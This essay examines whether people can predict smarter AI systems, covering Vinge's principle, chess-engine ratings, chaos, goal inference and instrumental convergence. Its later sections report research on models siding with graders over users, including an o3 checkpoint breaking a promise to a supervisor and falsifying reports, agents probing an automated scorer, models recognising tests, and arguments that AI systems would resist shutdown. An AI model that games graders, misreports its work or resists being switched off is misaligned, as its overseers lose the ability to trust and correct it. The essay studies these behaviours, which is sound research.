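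People can also understand a result afterwards without having foreseen it. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as suggesting, 35 days before the announcement, that a proof might come in 2050. Even if people can eventually understand every AI proof, they may not have time to study them all, since a single one can fill more than a thousand pages.

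## Can a weaker mind predict a stronger one when it knows the goal?

People can often follow a clever argument that they could never have predicted. Vinge's principle, the best-known claim about this limit, grew out of a problem in writing fiction. In 1962 Vernor Vinge, then in his last year of high school, planned a story about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. As Vinge recalls in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, his sister found the plot dull except for the chimpanzee that scientists would experiment on first. He wrote the chimpanzee's story, which *Analog* published in 1966 as "Bookworm, Run!", and left the "important" one about the man for later.

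He never wrote it. When he tried something similar, John W. Campbell, the editor who had bought the first story, replied: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Authors have to come up with everything their characters think, so it is hard for them to write a character cleverer than themselves. They can partly get around this. A crime writer may spend a month on a deduction her detective makes in a second, and she knows who the murderer is before he starts looking, but she can't give him an insight she never has.

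Vinge later applied the idea to the future, telling the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke in 2003 that if people create minds smarter than their own, the world afterwards will be "intrinsically unknowable" to those living before. He had to work around such minds in his own fiction, for example by having a disaster set technology back.

Vinge's principle is more modest, because it rules out only exact predictions of what a smarter agent will do. Yampolskiy quotes Bostrom's reply to Vinge. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would have the technology to reshape the world to suit its values, so those values would determine what the world looked like. If its creators could influence those values, they could predict a good deal.

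### Testing Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy's proof assumes that anyone who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could also make them, and so would be just as smart. But a person can copy the decisions only if her predictions are exact, arrive in time and cover every situation that comes up. If she predicts 95% of a chess engine's moves and her mistakes are independent, she has only a 13% chance of predicting all 40 of its moves in a game, and one wrong guess may lose the game. Someone who works through Deep Blue's program by hand will predict its move correctly, but centuries too late to play it. An Arbital reader raised this possibility to argue that Deep Blue is only faster than people, not better at chess. And someone who can predict an engine only when it is about to recapture a queen can't copy it for the rest of the game.

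Someone can also make the same decisions as a smarter mind without being as smart. A cheat who copies Stockfish's moves from his phone gets the results of one of the world's best chess engines without being good at chess. Arbital avoids this problem by limiting Vinge's principle to people without a machine to help them.

*Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), a paper on game theory, explicitly assumes that the human player knows the AI's strategy. It argues that, under this assumption, an AI can't outperform a rational human in every game if it can't foresee or control the human's choices. Without access to the strategy, the human has to guess it and respond to that guess, and the AI may be superhuman.

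Another version of the proof uses world models, which are agents' internal pictures of how their environments work. *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* argues that a more intelligent agent has a better model, and that nobody with a worse model can capture the better one well enough to predict what the agent will do. But predicting an action seldom requires knowing everything that went into it. A passenger who barely knows the city can still predict that the driver will stop at a red light. The essay also concedes that a weaker agent might cope by using a simpler or faster model, but calls this implausible because intelligent agents are under pressure to be fast and simple too, and artificial neural networks already run much faster than brains. That may be right, but it makes the case an argument about what is plausible in practice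 rather than a proof by contradiction.

Neither version rules out predicting a system by running a copy of it. Developers can do this before release, but the copy needs the same inputs that the original will receive, and developers usually can't know these in advance. Statistical predictions are also possible, and so is explaining a decision afterwards. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network design that added more than 100 rating points to the engine Leela Chess Zero. It also reports that networks of this kind contain features corresponding to familiar chess ideas, such as the fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once. The stronger engine was also easier to interpret than its predecessors.

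### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Someone who can't predict a stronger player's moves may still be able to predict the winner. *Belief in Intelligence* imagines Kasparov playing "Mr. G", a grandmaster who is not in the running for world champion. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell the two apart by their moves. He can only guess that each will play the best move he can find himself, so he would make the same guess for both players in the same position. Yet he expects Kasparov to win. Being unsure of a smarter agent's individual actions but confident of their outcome is called Vingean uncertainty.

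In one thought experiment, you play against Deep Blue and, before each of its moves, write down how likely you think each legal move is. If it has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, you might give each of them 5%. You then play RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random, using the probabilities you would have written down for Deep Blue in the same position. In any given position, your forecast for the next move is therefore the same for both opponents. But you expect to lose to Deep Blue and, unless your forecasts are very good, to beat RandomBlue, because sooner or later it will pick a terrible move.

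You would also react differently to a surprising move. If RandomBlue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably blundered, but if Deep Blue makes the same move, you suspect the move is better than you realised. According to *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, you learn something new about the consequences of the rules of chess from a stronger player's surprising move, and this should change what you expect to happen in the game.

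You can make the same forecast of two players' moves and still expect different results. Imagine a position where the player, either Deep Blue or RandomBlue, can move its bishop or its rook. One move wins and the other loses, but you can't tell which is which, so you give each a 50% chance, whichever player is choosing. Yet you are sure that Deep Blue will find the winning move, while RandomBlue will find it only half the time. In a game with ten such positions, RandomBlue has a 1 in 1,024 chance of choosing correctly every time.

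This can happen only because your computing power is limited. You know the rules and can see the board, so with unlimited computing power you could work out, for example, that the bishop move wins. You would then give that move a probability of 100%, and RandomBlue, using your probabilities, would play it every time, just like Deep Blue.

The same reasoning applies to a whole game. If *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on are the moves in order, then:

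P(game) = P(*m*₁) × P(*m*₂ given *m*₁) × P(*m*₃ given *m*₁ and *m*₂) × …

Your forecasts for single moves are the same for both opponents. If you would also reply to both in the same way, calculating the probability of every possible game would give you the same chance of beating each. You can expect different results only because you can't do this calculation. According to *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025), a chess player has about 31 legal moves on average, so there are roughly 800 trillion possible sequences for the next ten moves.

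*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) calls this kind of ignorance logical uncertainty. Its example is a box containing a very complicated machine that drops a ball out of one of two chutes. Someone may know exactly how the machine works and still not know which chute the ball will come out of. Standard probability theory leaves out this uncertainty because it assumes that people know everything that follows from what they believe.

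Outside chess, you may also lack facts that no amount of computing could give you. Suppose two thieves try to open a safe, and only one knows the combination. If you don't know it, your guess about the first number dialed will be the same for both thieves, but you will expect only the one who knows the combination to open the safe. The stronger player's actions depend on something you don't know, which in chess is a consequence of the rules and here is a fact about the world.

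Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew how it chose them. An AI system that designed a more intelligent successor would have to rely on the same kind of knowledge. Soares and Fallenstein would like the system to be able to reason that because its own thinking is sound and its successor thinks similarly, the successor's thinking must be sound too. But a system that reasons by formal logic can't safely accept this argument, because results related to Gödel's theorem show that doing so leads to contradictions. In 2014 researchers had only partial solutions, which worked in simplified models.

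### What ratings and moves reveal

Chess ratings make it possible to put numbers on Vingean uncertainty. If a player's rating is *D* points below her opponent's, the standard Elo formula gives the score she can expect from each game, counting a draw as half a point:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

When *D* is 800, 10^(*D*/400) is 100, so her expected score is 1/101, or about 1%. In 100 games she can expect one win or two draws. Her expected score is about 9% with a gap of 400 points and about 24% with a gap of 200.

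*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives Stockfish's rating on a list of chess programs as 3652 in April 2026. A program rated 2852 on the same list should therefore score about 1% against it. Someone who knew these two ratings could be almost certain which program would win, even without knowing how the pieces move.

Predicting Stockfish's moves is far harder. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) compared the moves people played against each other online with the moves that various versions of Stockfish would have chosen. The moves matched 33–41% of the time. Players would have been right that often if they had guessed that Stockfish would choose the same moves they did. They might have done better if they had been trying to predict Stockfish and had more time to think.

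Computer programs can do better than this. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained neural networks on Stockfish's evaluations of positions from 10 million games. The best of the smaller networks they tested chose Stockfish's move about 63% of the time. In a tournament, the largest network earned a rating of 2299, while the version of Stockfish it had learned from earned 2711. By the Elo formula, the network would be expected to score about 9% against that version.

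*Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* reports both measures for several programs that learned from Stockfish. The table adds each program's expected score against Stockfish, which was rated 2689 in the same tournament.

| Share of Stockfish's moves matched | Rating | Expected score against Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 1075 | 0.01% |
| 37% | 1467 | 0.1% |
| 41% | 1728 | 0.4% |
| 49% | 1995 | 1.8% |

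The best of these programs matched nearly half of Stockfish's moves but would probably still lose almost every game. This is why Yampolskiy's proof needs exact predictions. But the share of matched moves doesn't determine how strong a program is. Another program in the same tournament matched 29% and was rated 108 points below one that matched 27%. A move that differs from Stockfish's does no harm if it is equally good, but a single worse move can lose the game.

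A low success rate also doesn't show that the player being predicted is smarter. Monroe and colleagues' program, the best at predicting human moves, is right 57.1% of the time. People are hard to predict partly because different people make different mistakes. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) describes an earlier program that learned to predict players rated around 1100. When it played the moves it predicted, it reached a rating of 1487. It probably did better than those players because it always chose the most likely move, and so avoided blunders that only a few of them would make. A program that plays imperfect predictions can therefore be stronger or weaker than the players it learned from.

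A larger gap in ability makes the winner easier to predict, but it doesn't always make the moves harder to predict. Yampolskiy suggests, as a simple rule, that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence, and *If Anyone Builds It* claims that smarter AIs are harder to predict in detail. Evidence from the chess engine Stockfish doesn't fit these claims neatly. Of the versions compared with human players in 2020, the one that searched furthest ahead chose the same moves as the players most often. The three strongest versions shown matched people's moves almost equally often, although they differed considerably in strength. Strong engines often choose moves that people also find, because some good moves are easy to see.

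### When the outcome is uncertain too

A gap in chess ratings predicts the winner because both players want to win, one is much better, and the game is complicated enough for skill to matter. If any of these conditions fails, the prediction may fail too.

Suppose an engine is playing a variant of chess in which the first player to lose all their pieces wins. An onlooker who thinks it is playing ordinary chess will predict the wrong result, however well they judge its ability. Programmers choose a chess engine's goal, but the goals an AI system has picked up in training can be much harder to find out. A system may also choose good actions without following through. Ruoss and colleagues' program judged each position without remembering its earlier moves, so when several moves looked certain to win, it could keep switching between plans, and it sometimes failed to win games it had virtually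 won.

When two players are close in ability, knowing which is better doesn't reliably predict the result. In April 2026 Leela's rating was 3444, which gave it an expected score of 23% against Stockfish, and it has beaten Stockfish in tournaments. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game in which Leela was losing but built a fortress, a defensive position that the opponent can't break through. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still evaluated its own position as overwhelmingly better. For more than 100 moves, its evaluation corresponded to a chance of winning above 99%, but the game ended in a draw. Stockfish's calculations used the correct rules and its opponent's actual goal, and went far beyond what any person could do, but they still gave the wrong outcome.

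Ratings also depend on the opponents. Ruoss and colleagues' largest network was rated 2895 on the website Lichess against people, but only 2299 against other programs. They suggest that people may resign lost games that a program would keep playing, and that programs may punish the network's occasional mistakes more severely.

A large advantage in ability may not make up for a bad starting position. If Stockfish begins without its queen, a grandmaster with plenty of time should usually beat it, though a beginner will probably still lose. Stockfish is still the better player and aims to win, but the Elo formula describes games in which both sides start with the same pieces.

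In noughts and crosses, an adult who knows the basic strategies can be confident of drawing with a superintelligence, because skill beyond the basics gives no advantage against her. She may still be unable to predict its moves, since several opening moves lead to a draw and it could choose any of them. This unpredictability would not show that it was smarter than she is, since a coin toss is also unpredictable.

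### Limits from chaos

Other tasks are too hard for intelligence to make much difference. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, discuss chaotic systems, such as the weather, in which small errors grow exponentially. Forecasts are fairly reliable for a few days, but after about ten days, simulations do worse than a guess based on past weather in the same place.

If the error in a forecast doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless when the error is about a thousand times its original size, the forecast will be useful for ten days. Measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely would add only ten more days, because each extra day requires halving the initial error again. Heninger and Johnson argue that uncertainty at the scale of atoms, which no instrument can remove, eventually grows large enough to matter. A superintelligence therefore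 could not predict whether it will rain in a particular town on a particular afternoon a year from now. Someone who knew it had this goal should not expect it to succeed just because it is far more intelligent than any meteorologist.

It could still predict the statistics of many chaotic systems. People do this when they say that July in London will be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson add that in some systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably.

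Many goals don't require a long forecast. In the discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* on the forum LessWrong, one reader points out that a good pinball player keeps the ball in the parts of the table where she can control it, rather than trying to calculate where it will be in a minute. People likewise put roofs on their houses instead of waiting for perfect weather forecasts. Another reader suggests that an agent could steer a chaotic system with very small nudges if it measured the system precisely enough. Others reply that the agent would have to keep checking and correcting, and that other agents could work against it.

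Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain may make some human behaviour unpredictable, which could make people harder to manipulate. This offers limited protection, because a superintelligence could do what con artists do. They succeed without knowing exactly what their victims will think next, because they can watch how a victim reacts and change their story.

### Options the observer never considered

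Even in noughts and crosses, predicting a draw assumes that the players can only write in the squares. The game is simple, but a computer playing it is part of a much more complicated world. Arbital describes a hypothetical program that uses its computer's transistors as a radio transmitter, reaches the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its human opponent in the face.

Something similar has happened with a simple program. Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment in which Bird and Layzell (2002) used a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies and selects designs, to create a circuit that produces a regular oscillating signal. The resulting circuit used tracks on the circuit board as a radio to pick up and amplify signals from nearby computers. The algorithm would not have found this solution in a simulation that included only the features people thought relevant.

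Arbital calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if people can't foresee all the options it might use. The agent doesn't have to be more intelligent than they are, as the genetic algorithm shows.

In the strong form of uncontainability, people would not recognise the agent's plan as a good one even if they saw it beforehand. Arbital's example is an 11th-century household that wants to cool its rooms. The family might understand a plan to run river water over the walls, but they would not recognise a drawing of an air conditioner as a solution, because they lack the physics to see why it works. A patient teacher could explain it, but someone predicting an agent's plan in advance has no such teacher.

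People disagree about how many such options remain. Yampolskiy quotes the argument that people in the 10th century could not have foreseen the methods of the 20th, so we should not assume that we have found all the important laws of nature. This is good evidence that surprising options exist, but weaker evidence about what superior intelligence would add, because people in both centuries had the same kind of brain and the later methods took a thousand years of accumulated knowledge. Surprises may be more likely in human psychology than in chemistry, since people understand psychology less well and have often been surprised by new ways to influence one another.

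Well-tested science rules out some of a stronger mind's options. Yampolskiy's example is that even an arbitrarily smart agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. The physicist Michael Nielsen argues that people can use the laws of physics to rule out some futures, even if they can't predict which of the remaining ones a superintelligence would bring about.

Unforeseen options generally make a capable agent more likely to reach its goal, because it can succeed in ways that nobody thought to block. But they also make it harder to predict what else will happen along the way, or whether the solution will keep working. Bird and Layzell could reasonably have expected their algorithm to find a circuit that oscillated, but they could not have predicted from that alone that the circuit might stop working if someone switched off nearby computers.

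## What can be predicted when the goal is unknown?

Bird and Layzell knew what their algorithm was selecting for because they had chosen the criterion themselves. Vingean uncertainty, in which someone can't foresee an agent's actions but is confident of the outcome, depends on having this kind of knowledge of the agent's goal. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that nobody can know an advanced AI system's goal without already being able to predict what it will do. If they are right, a developer who can't foresee a system's actions can only assume that its goal matches ours.

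### Three meanings of "utility function"

A utility function gives each outcome a number, which is higher the more an agent prefers that outcome. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe three views of what such a function is and argue that none of them removes the need for prediction.

On one view, a utility function just summarises what a system does. For example, to say that rabbits desire carrots is to say that they tend to eat them. So to know that an AI system doesn't want to hurt people, we would first have to know that it tends not to hurt them, which is what we were trying to find out.

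This reasoning is circular only if the summary has to include future behaviour. Someone who has watched many rabbits eat carrots can reasonably expect the next rabbit to eat one too. But such a summary may not hold in circumstances unlike the ones already observed.

On another view, a system acquires its utility function in training, and people then have to find out what it acquired. The imagined robot, for example, seemed to have learned to solve mazes but had learned to prefer red. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a real case in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent also acquired the goal of collecting keys, and where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

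People can discover an agent's learned goal by putting the agent somewhere new and watching it, though Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that discovering the goal already requires predicting what the system will do. The test has to be safe to run and similar enough to the situations that matter. It may be hard to design for a very capable system, especially one that can tell when people are testing it.

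The remaining view is that engineers build the utility function in. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that knowing a built-in function would solve the problem, but they call such functions a technological fantasy for the systems most likely to become highly intelligent. Developers train these systems by reducing an error in their outputs, and we can't tell from the formula for the error what the trained system will try to achieve. Even when people specify exactly what they will reward, they may get behavior they didn't intend. Thorstad mentions an agent that was rewarded for keeping down the number of dry tomatoes it could see and learned to put a bucket over its head.

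The objection shows that people can't just assume they know an AI system's goals. But they may still be able to learn them by guessing a goal from some of the system's behaviour and testing the guess against the rest.

### Why behaviour doesn't settle the goal

Even someone who could predict everything an agent does might not know what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an observer who knows a person's entire policy, meaning what she would do in every situation. They treat this policy as the product of a reward function *R*, which specifies how much she values each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. The observer has to work out both from the policy alone.

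Suppose Nora can have an apple or a slice of cake, and always takes the apple. At least three accounts of her fit this equally well:

| Account of Nora | Value of apple | Value of cake | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes whatever she values most |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes whatever she values least |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes the apple regardless |

The same trick works for any agent. For every planner *p*, there is an opposite planner −*p* that treats each reward function as *p* would treat its negative. If the opposite planner receives the negative of Nora's reward function, the two minus signs cancel:

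(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = Nora's policy

Watching her make more choices can't help, because the two accounts agree about every choice she could ever make.

Preferring the simplest account does little to decide between the rational and anti-rational accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Changing two signs adds very little to a program, so the two accounts are almost equally simple.

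They also argue that the account most people would consider correct is more complicated than some absurd ones. A realistic account of Nora has to specify her biases, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate, and why it affects her less when she is buying wine. An account in which everything she does is exactly what she wanted needs only a description of her behaviour. Their argument for this is informal. The results also depend on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the correct account is the shortest.

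A shopkeeper who only wants to predict what Nora will buy doesn't need to know which account is right. But someone who wants to help her does, because an assistant who accepted the anti-rational account would bring her cake. The difference would also matter if Nora became better at getting what she wants, since she would keep taking the apple on the rational account but switch to cake on the anti-rational one. Developers face a similar question when they use one AI system's behaviour to guess what a more capable version will do.

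### How people read one another

People often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observing behaviour, about which preferences are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. Nobody seriously considers the possibility that Nora longs for cake and is perfectly bad at getting it. When a chess player loses, onlookers assume that he wanted to win and made a mistake. Such assumptions vary somewhat, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

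Simulation could supply many of these assumptions without anyone having to state them. Someone who imagines being Nora automatically assumes that she chooses the way they do and shares many of their likes and dislikes.

Our assumptions about what others probably want apply fairly well to dogs, since evolution gave dogs and people similar reasons to avoid pain and look for food, but they have much less support when applied to an AI system. The assumption that a system is roughly rational applies better to AI. If a system keeps reaching the same result by different routes, whatever obstacles people put in its way, it is reasonable to treat that result as its goal.

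Dennett based a theory of mind on this kind of reasoning. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he describes predicting something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and expect it to act accordingly. A chess player facing a computer does this when she assumes that it wants to win and has noticed that her queen is undefended. Dennett thought that if this method predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in enough detail, the system really does have beliefs and desires, however it works inside.

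Dennett's method rules out the anti-rational account of Nora because it assumes rationality from the start. He could add that the two accounts don't really differ for a simple machine, because a program that gives each option a penalty and picks the lowest behaves exactly like one that gives each option a value and picks the highest. That argument is less convincing for Nora, who may be pleased or disappointed with what she gets.

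Even if a system counts as having a goal just because attributing one to it successfully predicts its behavior, the predictions that have succeeded so far may not show which goal it has. While the robot was in the maze, "it wants to solve mazes" and "it wants to reach red things" predicted its movements equally well.

### Predictions for almost any goal

Some predictions might hold whatever the goal is. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones, and Bostrom later developed the idea, which he called instrumental convergence. It is meant to work without any analogy to humans. Bostrom thinks a highly intelligent agent could want almost anything, even just to make paperclips, so he warns against assuming that it will share our motives. The argument, which Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, examines in detail,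 goes roughly as follows:

1. An intelligent agent does whatever it expects to serve its final goal best.
2. For a wide range of final goals, an agent is more likely to succeed if it survives, keeps the same goal, becomes more capable and acquires resources.
3. Therefore, a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue these things.

For example, a system that only wants to calculate digits of π might have no fear of death. But it can't calculate anything if someone switches it off, and it could calculate more digits with more computers.

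Some researchers have tried to support the conclusion by counting goals. Suppose an agent can end up switched off or in one of three rooms. It values these four states at 3, 2, 1 and 0 in some order, and goes to the one it values most. Being switched off comes top in six of the 24 orders, so the agent stays on in 75% of cases. With 99 rooms, it would stay on in 99% of cases. Thorstad says that Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a much more general result of this kind in 2021. Roughly, if action A leaves an agent more options than action B, then at least as many ways of shuffling its values among the states favour A as favour B.

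Thorstad objects that the count depends on how people describe the states. He replaces the single "off" state with a place he calls Dreamland, where the agent can move between 12 harmless states, such as counting different sheep, but can never leave. Dreamland contains 12 of the 15 states, so the agent goes there in 80% of cases. If the counting argument is sound, developers could make AI systems safe by giving them a Dreamland. Turner and colleagues could reply that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between Dreamland and being switched off. But then the number of states no longer matters, and we again have to ask what the agent values. Thorstad adds that an agent acts on its actual values, not on shuffled versions of them.

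This is a strong objection to counting, but it doesn't affect the example of π, because switching that system off stops it from calculating no matter how many states we divide the world into.

Gallow also models knowing nothing about an agent's desires by treating them as drawn at random, independently for each complete way the world could turn out. An agent with only two options is then equally likely to prefer either, even if one is its own survival. With three or more options, it is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance.

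Suppose an agent can have outcome A, outcome B or a coin toss between outcomes C and D, and we draw its value for each outcome from the same bell curve. It will choose A about 35% of the time, B about 35% and the coin toss about 30%. The coin toss is less often the best option (and less often the worst) because its value is the average of two draws, which is less likely to be extreme than a single draw.

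When an agent makes several decisions in a row, Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping its current desires and towards choices that leave it more options later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. Self-improvement might even leave more to chance, because the agent can't tell what it will decide once it is smarter. He concludes that instrumental convergence gives at best weak support to Bostrom's view that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, disagree with Gallow about keeping current desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

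Gallow's random desires are strange, though. An agent might love one world containing a million paperclips and hate another that differs only in the position of a grain of sand. An agent that wants paperclips would value both worlds highly, and would have a use for metal and factories in nearly every situation. Gallow assumes random desires for the sake of argument, and he thinks it is fair to suspect that training makes some desires more likely than others. His result shows that predicting instrumental convergence requires some knowledge of the goal, even if only that it concerns lasting results in the outside world.

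Gallow and Thorstad also deny that an agent will pursue something just because it would help the agent achieve its goals. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his goals, but he isn't trying to become one because it would take too much of his time. A robot that wants only to bring someone milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources on the way. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, says that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. If promoting a goal only means making success more likely, buying a lottery ticket promotes early retirement, but hardly anyone would plan to retire that way.

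Thorstad points out that predicting a catastrophe also requires showing that the agent would seek so much power that people permanently lost control of their future. He says that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. The example shows that other values can outweigh the usefulness of a means. But the example is about a human, and whether an AI system would have similar scruples is part of the dispute. As evidence that it might, Thorstad reports asking GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons, but a system whose only goal was its questioner's approval would have given the same answer.

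### Does the argument assume a human way of planning?

According to Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, a system that models how outcomes depend on its actions, and selects actions that make some outcome likely, will tend to use the convergent instrumental strategies that its search can reach. It does not need fear, ambition or any other human emotion to do so. To resist being switched off, it would also need to know that it runs on a computer with an off switch, and that it is less likely to achieve its goals if someone switches it off.

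Chess engines compare moves by their consequences even though they don't resemble people, so this way of choosing isn't unique to humans. But the argument assumes a mind with a fairly stable goal that guides what it does in many situations. Thermostats don't have such minds, and people fit the description only partly, since they have many competing goals and often act out of habit. An AI system might fit it better or worse than people do.

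The prediction is hard to test on language models because they learn from human writing, which is full of characters who fight to stay alive. A model's resistance to being switched off would confirm the argument only if the model were planning to protect its goal, and it may instead be imitating those characters.

### Evidence about what current models pursue

Researchers can test particular systems instead of reasoning about all possible goals. Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's output and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. They hope the model will learn to do what they intend, but it may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Both kinds of model act alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, which is a practical version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

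In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models side with graders or users by changing what the models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents implied, for example, that graders preferred single quotation marks in code and users preferred double ones, while the other's implied the opposite. If each copy then tends to use the marks it believes graders prefer, the model is siding with graders over users.

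The researchers could have stated these preferences in the model's instructions, but a model might then recognise the test. In one such trial, a model sided with users because it thought graders would reward it for doing so. The researchers also tried their method on models they had trained to please graders, users or company leaders. The method usually identified the right group, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards graders in three of four tests.

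They then examined OpenAI's o3 model at four stages of one training run that did not include safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the model sided more with graders at later stages when they conflicted with users, OpenAI's leaders or an invented European law. When the conflict did not involve graders, its choices changed comparatively little.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then choose between keeping its promise and completing its task. One set of documents implied that graders rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and the other set reversed this.

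| Stage of training | Broke its promise when it believed graders rewarded completing tasks | Broke its promise when it believed graders rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The model's beliefs about graders made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later. Late in training, the model usually kept its promise when it believed graders wanted honesty, even though its documents implied that OpenAI's leaders preferred that it finish the task. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tempted the model to falsify reports.

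This is better evidence about a goal than ordinary behaviour could provide, because the researchers made the two explanations predict different actions. But it comes from one training run and mostly short tasks. The invented documents may also have changed more than the model's beliefs, and future models might detect planted beliefs.

The method also can't show why a model wants to please graders. It may value their approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as stopping its developers from changing it. According to the argument for instrumental convergence, an agent could have the second motive with almost any final goal.

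METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that AI agents involved in a hacking incident seemed mainly to want to learn how an automated scorer worked, not to steal answers. Greenblatt's summary of the same title (2026) explains that the investigators inferred the agents' motives from their written reasoning. This is more direct than inferring motives from actions alone, but Højmark and colleagues warn that a model can act on its beliefs about graders without writing them down.

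Knowing that a model sides with graders makes some of its behaviour predictable. A developer who knew this about the late version of o3 could have predicted that it would usually keep its promise if it thought graders rewarded honesty. She would have been much less able to predict what it would do if it thought nobody was grading it.

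## Can AI systems tell us how they work?

A developer who can't infer a model's goals from its behaviour could ask the model about them. Language models readily answer questions about their own thoughts and motives. But they learned from human writing, in which people often describe their inner lives, so a model could describe an inner life convincingly without examining anything inside itself.

Researchers can also study a model's internal computations to explain its behaviour, an approach called interpretability. Neither method requires anyone to imagine being the model, so either might work where the human analogy fails.

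Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions that a self-report must meet to show introspection:

1. It is accurate.
2. It depends on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. A model that calls itself a language model is right, but it may only be repeating what developers trained it to say.
3. The model has not inferred it from its own earlier output. If a model notices that it keeps mentioning the sea, any reader could have noticed the same thing.
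4. The model registers the state before putting it into words. If researchers stimulate a model to say "love" and ask what it is thinking about, the answer "love" may show only an impulse to produce that word.

### Does a model know itself better than another model does?

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained one language model to predict its own answers and trained a second on the first one's behaviour to make the same predictions. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, which suggests that it had information about itself that the second lacked.

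Self-prediction may require very little self-knowledge, though. If someone asks a model whether its answer to a question would begin with a vowel, it could work out the answer, check the first letter and report only whether it is a vowel. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues point out in *Self-Interpretability* (2025) that a model could predict its answers this way without knowing anything about why it answers as it does. People who predict others by simulating them can likewise be right without understanding the mental process they are using.

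Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) also object, in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, that the second model may do worse just because it is a different model with different training data. Similarly, an English speaker who has studied a Parisian's letters may predict her next letter less well than she can simply because his French is worse.

Plunkett's team, which included the lead author of the renters study, tested whether models could report how they choose. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini extra training on 5,000 choices by 100 imaginary agents. For instance, Macbeth always chose between flats, and Thor between refrigerators. Each agent had random weights for five attributes, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The training examples included the agents' choices but not their weights.

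The researchers then had the models make new choices for the agents and worked out which weights best fitted those choices. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. They then trained the models on examples of correct reports for some agents and tested them on other agents. The table gives the correlations between reported and fitted weights.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
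|---|---|---|
| Original model, which had not seen the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same model after training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The last figures are close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for renters choosing homes, but the two are only roughly comparable. The human figure is an average of separate correlations for each person, while the models' figures cover 500 attributes from 100 kinds of choice. The renters also had no practice in reporting how much weight they gave each attribute.

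Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training on Macbeth's choices may also have taught the models to describe Macbeth as someone who likes low ceilings. A person who had read the same 50 choices could describe Macbeth's taste too, and the researchers did not compare the models with such a person.

Training in reporting also helped with agents the models had never seen, such as Jean Valjean choosing between cereals. The correlation for these agents rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o mini. Nobody had given the models these agents' preferences, so the training had done more than teach them to recite what they had learned about particular agents. But common sense about what such a person would want from a cereal could have guided both the choices and the reports.

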